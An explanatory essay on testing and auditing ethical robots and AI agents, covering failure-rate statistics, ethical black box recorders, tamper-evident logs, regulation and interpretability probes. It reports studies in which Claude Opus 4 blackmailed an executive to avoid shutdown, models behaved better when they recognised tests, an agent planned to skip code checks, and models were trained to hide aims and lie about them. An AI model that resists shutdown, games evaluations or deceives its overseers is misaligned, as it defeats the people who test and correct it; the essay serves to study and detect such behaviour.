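Suppose a model passes every test. It could still fail in use, and statistics can limit how often, under certain assumptions. If the model fails with probability p and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

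(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 cases. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 may not be good enough. If a manufacturer's care robots make a million decisions a day between them, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. To bound the rate at one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure. By the same reasoning, a perfect score on GenEth's 28 questions would have bounded the failure rate at only about 10%, even if the questions had been a random sample of real cases.

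The bound applies only if testers draw cases at random from the conditions in which people will use the machine, so that each kind of case is as common in the test as in use. This is the assumption that fails most often, because test questions are seldom a random sample. If a philosopher writes 3,000 dilemmas and the machine makes no errors on them, that doesn't establish how it will perform during night shifts on a hospital ward.

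The tests may not be independent either. A tester might write 100 dilemmas and have a program produce 30 versions of each. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits rarely change a verdict, so a model that passes one version will probably pass the other 29. If all the versions of a dilemma pass or fail together, the tester has only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

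The bound also assumes that whoever marks the answers notices every failure. If the marker misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound applies only to the version tested, because an update to the model or new instructions from the company that sells it could change the failure rate.

Even if every assumption holds, the bound gives every failure the same weight, so a regulator needs to count serious failures separately. A random sample can also miss a rare danger. If one case in 10,000 involves a patient choking while another is calling, a random sample of 3,000 cases has about a 74% chance of containing no such case.

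### Searching for hard cases

Testers can search for such cases deliberately. In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues propose a way to automate the search. A program generates scenarios, runs the machine in them and passes the machine's actions to an oracle, the software-testing term for a procedure that judges whether each result is acceptable.

Their example is a driverless car with an ambulance behind it. The car has three duties, and the oracle gives each breach a value: −0.5 for damaging another car, −1 for not giving way to the ambulance and −2 for hitting a person. The oracle compares what the car did with the best action open to it, and fails the car if the difference is larger than a set tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 and the car blocks the ambulance:

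| What giving way would involve | Value of giving way | Value of blocking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging another car | −0.5 | −1 | Fail, because blocking is 0.5 worse |
| Hitting a pedestrian | −2 | −1 | Pass, because blocking is the better action |

The search aims to find scenarios in which the machine clearly breaks a rule, for example by blocking an ambulance when it could easily move over. It also aims to create conflicts in which the options are almost equally good, since these are more likely to expose faults in the rules themselves. To avoid repeating the same situation, the program can aim to cover every pair of conflicting duties, which means 3 pairs for three duties and 45 for ten.

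People with different moral views can use different oracles. A consequentialist oracle adds up the effects on everyone involved, giving each person a weight. An oracle based on virtue ethics compares the car's behaviour with that of an ideal driver, whom Akintunde and colleagues call a "robotic saint". In each case, the people concerned review a selection of results, and the program adjusts the oracle when they disagree. This could catch a mistake like the smart home's refusal to evacuate, if the selection included a fire.

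Akintunde and colleagues describe an initial proposal and do not report tests on a real machine. Their method would also be harder to apply to a language model than to a car. The oracle for a car can check whether it hit the pedestrian, but the oracle for a chatbot would have to judge free-form text, and people disagreed about a third of such replies in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's check. The 3/n formula also can't be applied to a clean record on difficult scenarios, because the program chose them for their difficulty and not for how often they occur. Testers need searches to find faults and random samples to estimate how often the machine fails.

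### Stock dilemmas

Many tests of ethical machines have used only a handful of scenarios. A 2020 survey by Nallur found that simulated dilemmas were the most popular way to evaluate such machines, and that the trolley problem was the most popular dilemma. Other dilemmas include a robot that must decide whether to enter a burning room to save an object without knowing how much its owner values it, and a care robot that lies to make its patient exercise. Researchers have tested language models in the same way. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tests them on the standard trolley problem and on variants, some of them absurd.

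Nallur acknowledges that these dilemmas may illustrate only one kind of decision, apply to few settings and reflect the biases of the engineers who chose them. Adding dilemmas from more settings would help with the second problem. Nallur expects engineers to keep using dilemmas anyway, because they need a common benchmark and nobody has offered a better one.

A trolley problem can show which of two conflicting principles a machine follows. It is much less informative about ordinary work, because it lists every option, states each outcome with certainty and includes few irrelevant details. A care robot has to notice for itself that a patient who has complained about lunch every day this week is now having trouble swallowing it. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) was designed to test this skill by comparing models with lay people and professional philosophers on new scenarios that do not point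 out the relevant features. Shaw and colleagues cite it as a source for the concern that models may struggle to identify those features.

### From answers to actions

A model can also give good answers and then act badly. Researchers increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks by sending emails, running programs and using other tools. Most of the tests above measure what a model says somebody should do, not what it does when it has a task to finish.

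*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checks whether 17 models' answers to moral questionnaires match the advice they give on practical dilemmas. Giving advice is closer to real use than answering a questionnaire, but it still doesn't show how a model would act. Shaw and colleagues cite several studies that found a "value-action gap" between the values models state and those their actions imply.

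For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where each model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Several models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway, so a questionnaire about blackmail would not have revealed the problem. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and the 96% figure is not an estimate of how often models blackmail people in ordinary use.

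### Under test and in use

The same researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the belief changed the behaviour, but it suggests that a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

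Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of AI agents doing tasks than on ordinary chats.

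This undermines the 3/n bound more seriously than a shortage of tests does. Suppose a model fails in 1% of real cases but never fails when it detects a test. If it detects 90% of tests, 3,000 tests will produce about 3 failures instead of 30. If it detects all of them, it will have no failures, and the testers will report a bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would push the reported bound even further below the true rate.

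Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real work, including the typing errors, dull tasks and irrelevant details that invented scenarios usually lack. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release, if someone has kept a record of it.

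## What can an ethical black box show after an accident?

A machine that passed its tests may still fail in someone's home, and people will need to find out why. In aviation, investigators can use flight data recorders, which date from 1958. A modern one stores more than 1,000 kinds of measurement and typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed an equivalent for robots and other autonomous systems that would continuously record their sensor readings and relevant internal states. Alan Winfield built the robot that kept people out of a hole, and Marina Jirotka is a computer scientist at Oxford.

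An ethical black box is a recorder, like the black box on an aircraft. In AI, "black box" usually means a system whose workings nobody can see. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) explain in a footnote to *Robot Accident Investigation* that the recorder is called ethical because "it would be unethical not to have one", so the word refers to the people who deploy the robot.

So despite its name, an ethical black box need not store anything about ethics. But Charisi and colleagues think it should store the internal states of the robot's ethical governor. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) notes that somebody must first decide which ethical measures to collect. This would be fairly easy for ETHAN, the emergency planner, because the recorder could copy its labelled plans and their ranking.

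The recorder could also store ETHAN's beliefs, which the proofs take as given. After an accident, an investigator could then tell whether the machine failed to detect a person in danger or detected the person and did something else.

### The draft standard

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, set out a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder keeps three kinds of record:

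- a single record about the robot, with its name, its manufacturer and the contact details of a responsible person
- a single record about the log, with the number of entries and the dates of the oldest and newest
- many "robot data" records, which store what the robot sensed and did.

The robot data can include battery level, touch and infrared readings, temperature, sound, camera images, user commands, the robot's replies and WiFi status. For each motor, the recorder can store both the position the software commanded and the position the motor reached. If the software sent a command to lift an arm and the arm stayed down, the investigator can check for a jammed motor before attributing the accident to the robot's decision.

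Another field holds the decision as a four-digit code, with an optional reason. In the draft's example, a robot turns left to avoid something on its right, and the recorder stores code 0020 with the words "obstacle detected".

The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten. Commands go into the log when they occur. Once the memory is full, each new record overwrites the oldest, so a recorder with room for 400 records, at one every two seconds, would keep about the last 13 minutes.

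Sampling saves a lot of storage space. *Boxi* (2025) describes a set of sensors for robotics research whose full recordings take up about 25 gigabytes every ten minutes, or 3.6 terabytes a day if it ran continuously. But a person can fall in much less than the ten seconds between images, so the camera records may show her standing in one image and on the floor in the next, without showing the fall.

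Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, because a recorder that affected the robot could itself cause an accident. This rule may be hard to follow. According to *ros2probe* (2026), the standard logging tools for ROS 2, the software that connects the parts of many modern robots, disturb the system they record. The rule also conflicts with another use the draft proposes, helping the robot answer the question "Why did you just do that?" The robot would have to read the log to answer from it, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the rule.

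*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) leaves much of what is recorded up to the manufacturer. Every field in a robot data record is optional except bookkeeping such as the time, so a recorder could comply without storing anything the robot sensed or decided. The draft has no standard field for what the robot inferred about its user, such as whether she had fallen, although manufacturers can add their own fields. It also doesn't cover encryption or who may read the log. Winfield describes the draft as incomplete and says it specifies only the data and their format.

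Even small errors in a log can matter. One of the draft's sample logs gives the same time, 08:40:27.1, for a command to halt and a command to run, presumably because of a copying mistake, since the run command appears between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. In a real inquiry, someone who sorted the records by time would think the user had given two contradictory commands at once, while someone who read them in their stored order would think the halt command had been in force for about 11 seconds.

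### A robot that did not call for help

*Robot Accident Investigation* works through a fictional case. Rose, an elderly woman, lives alone with a robot that should raise the alarm if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the kitchen floor. The robot is wandering around the flat and has not called anyone.

Suppose the robot had kept this log, an invented example based on the draft standard's fields:

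| Time | WiFi | Motors | Sound | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01:50 | Connected | Still | Television | Wait: no task |
| 14:02:00 | Lost | Still | Television | Ask Rose for help: no connection |
| 14:02:10 | Lost | Still | A thud | Wait: no reply |
| 14:02:20 | Lost | Moving | A faint voice | Patrol: no fall detected |
| 14:02:30 | Lost | Moving | A faint voice | Patrol: no fall detected |

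The log contains no commands from Rose in this period, and the more frequent motor records show no movement until 14:02:14. An investigator could use it to test several explanations:

| Possible explanation | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The robot had run out of power | Excluded, because it was moving afterwards |
| The robot knocked Rose over | Excluded if the thud was her fall, because its motors were still |
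| The robot could not send an alert | Confirmed, if it relied on WiFi |
| The robot did not understand her call | Likely, because the microphone picked up a voice but the software produced no command |
| The robot detected the fall and chose not to report it | Contradicted by the recorded reason |

The last row depends on the reason field, which the draft makes optional. Without it, the log would contain only the code for "patrol". A robot that had detected the fall but was respecting Rose's wish that it never call anyone could leave the same record as one that had not detected the fall. The fix might be different rules in the first case and better sensors in the second.

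Suppose the recorded reason had been "fall detected, user declined help". This would show what the robot did and which consideration it acted on, but not whether it should have accepted her refusal if she had just hit her head. People would have to judge that as they would judge a carer's decision, with the advantage of knowing what information the robot had.

In the published case, the log shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the flat's central hub over the previous 24 hours, that some of its sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The log does not show why the sensors were failing. A likely cause emerges when the cleaner tells the investigators that she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week, as the retirement complex requires.

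The investigators then use why-because analysis. For each earlier event, they ask whether the accident would still have happened without it. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but the bracelet also sent its signal through the hub, so wearing it would not have brought help. Even with working sensors, the robot would have detected the fall but been unable to report it. The investigators' first recommendation is therefore a backup connection through the mobile phone network.

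### Staged accidents

To find out how well this would work with real investigators, Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues staged accidents in the five-year RoboTIPS project. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, planned the first, based on Rose's fall. After the pandemic closed the laboratory, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021), in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, ran online interviews in which people played witnesses who had found her.

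The team staged a pilot in Bristol in April 2022 with a Pepper humanoid robot. Five colleagues played the victim, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the building manager, and only the victim knew the full story. Two investigators from Oxford, who had not seen the accident, inspected the scene, read the log and interviewed the witnesses. According to Winfield, they correctly deduced the robot's role. Winfield withheld their detailed findings so that the team could use the scenario again. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that a new pair of investigators also reached the right answer in July 2022.

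In June 2023 the team investigated a psychological harm. In the scenario, a girl had become so attached to her robot dog that the relationship was addictive and stressful, and a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The researchers did not act out the harm, for ethical and practical reasons, but investigators used testimony and the log to find out why the robot had misbehaved. Harm of this kind could be harder to trace in real life, because an attachment may take months to form and a recorder that overwrites its memory every day would keep only the most recent records.

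The most fully reported trial took place in February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two incidents in a mock warehouse. In the first, Paul, wearing a powered exoskeleton to help him lift boxes, argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on alone against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. He later says the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands.

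The recorder took 12 readings a second. Half covered the muscle sensors and the resulting decisions to move the elbows, and half covered the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, the recorder captured nothing from the muscle sensors because of an unplanned fault.

This made the first incident hard to resolve. The log showed no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but without the muscle data the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion. They were much more confident about the second incident. All the readings had dropped to zero when Paul was hurt, so they concluded, correctly, that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had planned to disconnect it.

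Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power failure, but later in the paper they note that a fault in the recorder could also produce zeros. They recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is on and working. If the heartbeats had continued while the readings were zero, the investigators could have ruled out a power cut.

The investigators had also found the data hard to read and wanted a way to play them back. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) suggests a similar tool for humanoid robots, with a time slider and a 3D reconstruction of the robot's position. The exoskeleton investigators thought they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. But they also warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading, because it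 records only part of what happened.

The trials are good evidence that investigators can use a recorder, but they do not measure how much it helps. Each team had both a log and witnesses, and the organisers had chosen the scenario and knew what the recorder would store. A fairer test would give some teams only the testimony and others the log as well, then compare their answers. It would also include faults that the recorder's designers had not expected.

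### Protecting the log

Someone responsible for an accident may want to change the log. The draft standard gives each record a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, which can reveal accidental damage. The checksum gives little protection against fraud, because a person who changes "fall detected" to "no fall detected" can calculate a new one.

Developers of software agents have the same problem. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the American standards agency NIST has identified this gap and called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

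Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a system that makes tampering visible. Each record eᵢ contains a fingerprint of the record before it:

eᵢ.prev = H(eᵢ₋₁)

H is a cryptographic hash function. It turns a record of any length into a short string, called a fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a different record with the same fingerprint. If someone alters record 50, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in record 51. The forger could rewrite record 51 and every later record to match, so the system regularly publishes a combined fingerprint of the log on a public blockchain, where the operator cannot change it. In tests, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered record and raised no false alarms. It typically added about 48 millionths of a second to each action.

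These checks protect what the recorder has already stored, but they cannot ensure that every event reaches it. An attacker who takes over the computer can add false entries from then on. A dishonest manufacturer could also program its robot to write "no fall detected" every time, and the chain of fingerprints would still pass the checks.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains this weakness by comparison with aircraft. People trust a flight recorder because someone other than the airline built and sealed it, and an independent investigator controls how it is opened and read. An agent's log is more like a logbook that the crew write themselves. The paper proposes adding a hardware component, endorsed by its own manufacturer, that can confirm which platform wrote the log. A care robot would need a similar safeguard if the company that made it also made its recorder.

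### When a neural network made the decision

A rule-based robot can store the rule it applied as its reason, but a neural network has no such rule. Its designers could have the black box record that the network gave the camera image a "fall score" of 0.31, below the 0.5 needed for an alarm. Investigators would then know that the network had missed the fall and that the rule for raising alarms had worked as designed, but not why the score was so low.

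Investigators could learn more by running the network again, if the recorder had kept its exact input and the version of the software. Suppose a table hid Rose's legs from the camera. If the score rises to 0.9 when the investigators edit the table out of the image, the table probably contributed to the failure. But a recorder that keeps one image every ten seconds may not have the image that the network used. To explain how the network got from the input to the score, they would need interpretability research.

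Language models also produce a chain of thought, and researchers disagree about whether to record it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, think it can help investigators identify causes. They cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary information, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

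Their recorder instead stores eight things about each action: what the agent proposed, which automatic checks it passed, whether a person approved it, what the software then did, what changed, what information the agent had used, which software versions were running, and who had delegated the task. If an agent deletes a company's database, these records should show which command did it and whether anyone approved it, but they may not show whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or understood and disregarded them.

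A chain of thought could help answer that question, so there is a good case for storing it with restricted access. Investigators should treat it like a witness's statement and check it against the agent's actions, because it may be incomplete, as the experiments with hints showed. Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that penalising a model for thinking about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour.

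They also warn against looking only at the agent's reasoning. If an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger, it may have mistaken text on a web page for an instruction. But somebody put that text there, and the developer may have failed to filter it out. Investigators therefore need the page's contents and documents about the system as well as a record of what the agent did.

### Who may read the log

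A recorder in Rose's flat could record her voice and image all day. It would also record her cleaner and neighbour, who may never have agreed to it. The Next Web (2022) mentions that a recorder could even hold brainwave data, which might matter for a bionic limb. Overwriting old data after an hour would protect people's privacy, but would also destroy evidence if nobody found Rose until the evening.

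Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. But each batch of events also has a master key, and a court that obtained it could read the whole batch.

Manufacturers have secrets to protect. Winfield and colleagues note that investigators of fatal crashes involving automated cars have needed the manufacturers' help, both to understand the autopilot and to get data from its proprietary recorder. An open standard would solve only part of this problem. Anyone could read the format, but the manufacturer or operator chooses what the decision codes mean, so an investigator would need a list of those meanings to interpret a code such as "0031". The paper recommends including one of the manufacturer's senior engineers in the investigation alongside independent experts. This is practical,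 but the independent experts should have the list too, or they will depend on a company with an interest in the result.

Another question is whether lawyers should be able to use the log. In aviation, the law separates safety investigations from attempts to assign blame so that people will speak openly. But Winfield and Jirotka want the ethical black box to help establish accountability and responsibility. If Rose's family can use the log to sue, the manufacturer has a reason to record as little as possible, and the draft's optional fields would allow this. If the family can't use it, they may never be able to prove that the robot was at fault. A law requiring a minimum set of fields would make it somewhat harder for the manufacturer to avoid blame, whether or not lawyers could use the log.

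### What the law requires

Winfield and Jirotka want the law to require a recorder in all robots and some other AI systems, according to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* Existing laws are narrower:

| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor the system | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
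| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines with self-evolving behaviour must record data on safety-related decisions | From 20 January 2027 |
| EU General Safety Regulation | Vehicles must record data such as speed and braking just before, during and after a crash | All new cars and vans since July 2024, new types of lorry and bus since January 2026, and all new lorries and buses from January 2029 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars with automated lane-keeping must record when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre | Since January 2021, in countries that apply it |

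The AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems does not yet apply to anyone. The rules for these systems were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone those dates. Once the duty applies, companies will generally have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. For most systems, the Act does not list what the logs must record, so two care robots could both comply and leave very different evidence.

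The Machinery Regulation comes closer to an ethical black box, because it covers the machine's decisions and requires the data to be available for a year. But it covers only safety decisions, and the data are meant to show national authorities that the machine complies. The regulation gives someone in Rose's position no right to see the data.

The rules for vehicles give more weight to privacy. Under the General Safety Regulation, the crash recorder must not store anything that could identify the individual vehicle or its owner, and national authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis. The record required by UN Regulation 157 can help establish whether the driver or the automated system was in control when a car hit someone. If the system was in control, investigators would need further data to find out how it chose between braking and swerving.

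## Can the internal states of a learned model show why it acted?

Suppose the recorder in Rose's flat had stored every number the robot's neural network calculated, as well as the fall score of 0.31. The investigators would have a complete record of how the network reached that score, but at first they would understand almost none of it.

A rule-based agent is much easier to inspect than a language model. ETHAN stores its beliefs and the ranks of its ethical concerns under names that programmers chose, so an investigator can read that it believed a plan endangered a person and that this concern had rank 3. The numbers inside a language model have no such names. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in 32 successive layers. Each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token, so a message of 100 tokens produces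 about 13 million numbers.

### Probes

A probe is a small program that predicts a concept from a model's internal activity. To build one for pain, researchers would run the model on many sentences, only some of which are about people in pain, and copy the numbers from one layer. They would then look for weights that separate the two groups:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of numbers from the layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and b, and predicts pain if the score is above 0. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences.

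Probes can detect moral concepts too. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes on three small models for six kinds of moral concern, including harm, fairness and loyalty. Each probe had to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. The same researcher had earlier found that a probe could detect moral content from a model's earliest layer. A model has done little processing by then, so the probe may have been responding mainly to the words in the sentence.

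### Splitting activity into features

A probe can find only the concept it was built for. A sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that researchers train on the first one's activity, does not need a list of concepts in advance. It rewrites the activity as a sum of patterns:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The design keeps nearly all f values at zero, so a few features account for each token. One autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features, of which about 64 are active at a time.

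Somebody still has to work out what each feature means, usually by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 suggest meanings and asked five people to check them. Some of the results are convincing, such as classing a feature for graphic descriptions of suffering under care. Others are doubtful, such as classing a feature for the strength of research evidence under fairness, and one for job titles like "assistant professor" under authority. An auditor who saw the "fairness" feature active during a hiring decision might wrongly conclude that the model had considered whether the decision was fair.

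### Changing the activity

Even a perfect probe or a well-named feature does not prove that the model uses the concept. Imagine a tiny network that decides whether a care robot should call a doctor. It holds two numbers, p for the patient's pain and t for the hours since she refused her tablet, and it calculates:

call score = (0 × p) + t − 4

The robot calls if the score is above 0. A probe could read the patient's pain from p without error, but pain has no effect on the decision, which depends only on whether four hours have passed. The network might hold p for another purpose, such as choosing a sympathetic tone of voice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the same distinction about deception, where an internal signal could be causally important or merely a "side product".

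Researchers can tell the difference by intervening, which means changing one part of the activity and letting the network finish its calculation:

| Intervention | Pain (p) | Hours (t) | Call score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | −1 | Do not call |
| Increase pain | 9 | 3 | −1 | Do not call |
| Increase hours | 2 | 5 | 1 | Call |

In a language model, researchers usually add a multiple of a pattern to the activity:

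h′ = h + αv

Here v is the pattern for a concept, and α sets how much of it to add. A negative α weakens the concept.

Strengthening a concept shows that it can affect a decision, but not that it did so in a particular case. To investigate a real call to the doctor, researchers should weaken the concept in that case and check whether the robot still calls. If it does, the concept may still have played a part, because a network can represent the same concept in several ways. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, built probes that distinguished deceptive arguments from honest ones with over 90% accuracy in the best cases. They then repeatedly removed the pattern a probe had used and looked for another that worked. They found about 20 patterns in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones, so removing a single pattern would leave many others.

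### Moral concepts inside language models

Yu and colleagues combined all these techniques in their study of 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models formed seven pairs, each with a base model, trained mainly to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers looked for five concerns from moral foundations theory in psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

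They gathered about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each concern, such as a teenager laughing at someone struggling with groceries, and about 200 that broke only social conventions. In each layer, they subtracted the average activity for the convention scenarios from the average for a concern's scenarios to get a pattern for that concern.

Yu and colleagues tested the patterns on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In every base model, each of the five patterns distinguished posts about its concern from the comparison posts in at least one layer. The differences on these real posts were modest, although Yu and colleagues call the concerns "highly separable". The best base model had an average AUC of 66% across the five concerns. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen post about the concern scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post, so 50% is no better than guessing.

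The layers where the moral patterns were clearest varied between model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, individual features matched the patterns best around the middle, at layer 19 in the base model and layer 15 in the instruction-trained one. In Qwen2.5 7B, the match was good in the early layers, worse in the middle and best near the end. In Qwen3 30B, it rose sharply only near the end. The researchers had autoencoders for only some of the models and examined every fourth layer, so they may have missed the exact peaks. An auditor who developed a method on one model could not assume that the same layers would be the right ones to examine in another.

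The models' concepts also didn't match the groups in moral foundations theory. The theory groups fairness with care, but in 12 of the 14 models fairness was closer to authority. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of the theory's grouping either, although that test was too small to rule it out. If researchers look only for the theory's five concerns, they may miss distinctions that affect a model's decisions more.

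Yu and colleagues strengthened or weakened each pattern by up to 20% of the usual size of the layer's activity while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the ratings moved steadily in the expected direction. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked, so the interventions had not simply damaged the models. Using only the ten features that best matched a concern had an even larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons.

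This is much better evidence than a probe could provide, because it shows the patterns can affect moral answers. However, the researchers tried every layer and reported the one with the strongest suitable response, so the figure of 68 means the method worked in at least one layer. The effects could also be small. For the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the reported slope of 1.42 implies the largest change moved a rating by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

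Questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to conduct, as the blackmail experiment suggests. To find out whether compassion leads a model to call a doctor, researchers would need to weaken the care pattern while the model was looking after a patient. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly measure side effects that would matter in use, such as changes in the model's bias or refusals.

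### Detecting lies and hidden aims

A model that lies about its aims can pass a test that relies on its answers, so several groups have tried to detect lying from internal activity. To measure how well a detector works, they need models that are known to be lying, and these are difficult to produce. For example, a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to represent it as green, or may just repeat the phrase, and it wouldn't be lying in either case.

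In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tackled this problem by training 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One kind of model treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine form, which is good evidence that it has the information it denies having.

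The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing gives 50%. Two kinds of probe scored 85% and 81% on ordinary models instructed to lie, but only 52% and 65% on the models trained to lie. A separate model that read the chain of thought did better, at 82%, but the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other evidence.

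Later that year, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues obtained much better results in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They trained probes on up to 152,980 conversations, about half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to treat as false. Their best probes read several layers and many tokens at once. After a model denied having a hidden aim, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

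They tried this on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. On five of the eight, the chance that a lie scored higher than an honest denial was between 90% and 99.7%. It was 81% and 83% on the two models that hid the user's gender. On a model trained to do badly at mathematics, it was 63%, but it rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

The researchers' own model steers business customers towards renting computers from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denies doing so, but it behaves normally with free users. The probe caught nearly all the false denials to business customers. When the researchers told the model that it was talking to a free user and asked about the same aim, the probe caught almost none. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role with free users, may in some sense believe that it has no hidden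 aim. An auditor who questioned it only as a free user could therefore miss the problem even with an excellent lie detector.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a test on records of AI agents doing tasks under pressure. Its probe for falsified information had an AUC of 97.9% but missed many cases under a strict limit on false alarms.

| What the probe had to detect | Cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
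| Denial of the Bird Labs aim to a business customer | 94% | 2% |
| Denial of the Bird Labs aim to a free user | 2% | 2% |
| An agent falsifying information | 56.8% | 2% |
| An agent falsifying information, with a stricter limit | 18.9% | 1% |
| An agent falsifying, concealing or being evasive | 35.9% | 2% |

The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the probe measured the activity of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of the agents' actions. The results therefore show that a model's activity can reveal deception in a text it is processing, but they do not show what was happening inside Gemini when it acted.

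Even a false-alarm rate of 2% can be too high if lies are rare. Suppose a care robot gives 100,000 answers, 100 of which are lies. A probe that caught 94 of the lies would also raise 1,998 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 22 would be real. This may be acceptable if each alarm triggers a quick further check, but not if each alarm switches off a robot that somebody depends on.

The probes may also add less than their scores suggest. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared them with a simpler method that measures how likely the model is to answer "No" rather than "Yes" when asked whether it was truthful. This method detected hidden aims of this kind about as well, with a median AUC of 91.3% across the eight models, compared with 90.8% for one of their best probes of the model's internal activity.

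A lie detector also covers only a small part of ethics. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes look for statements that the model treats as false, not for statements that are true but misleading. They would not flag a robot that openly admitted to ignoring its patients at night, because the robot would not be lying.

### Audits before release

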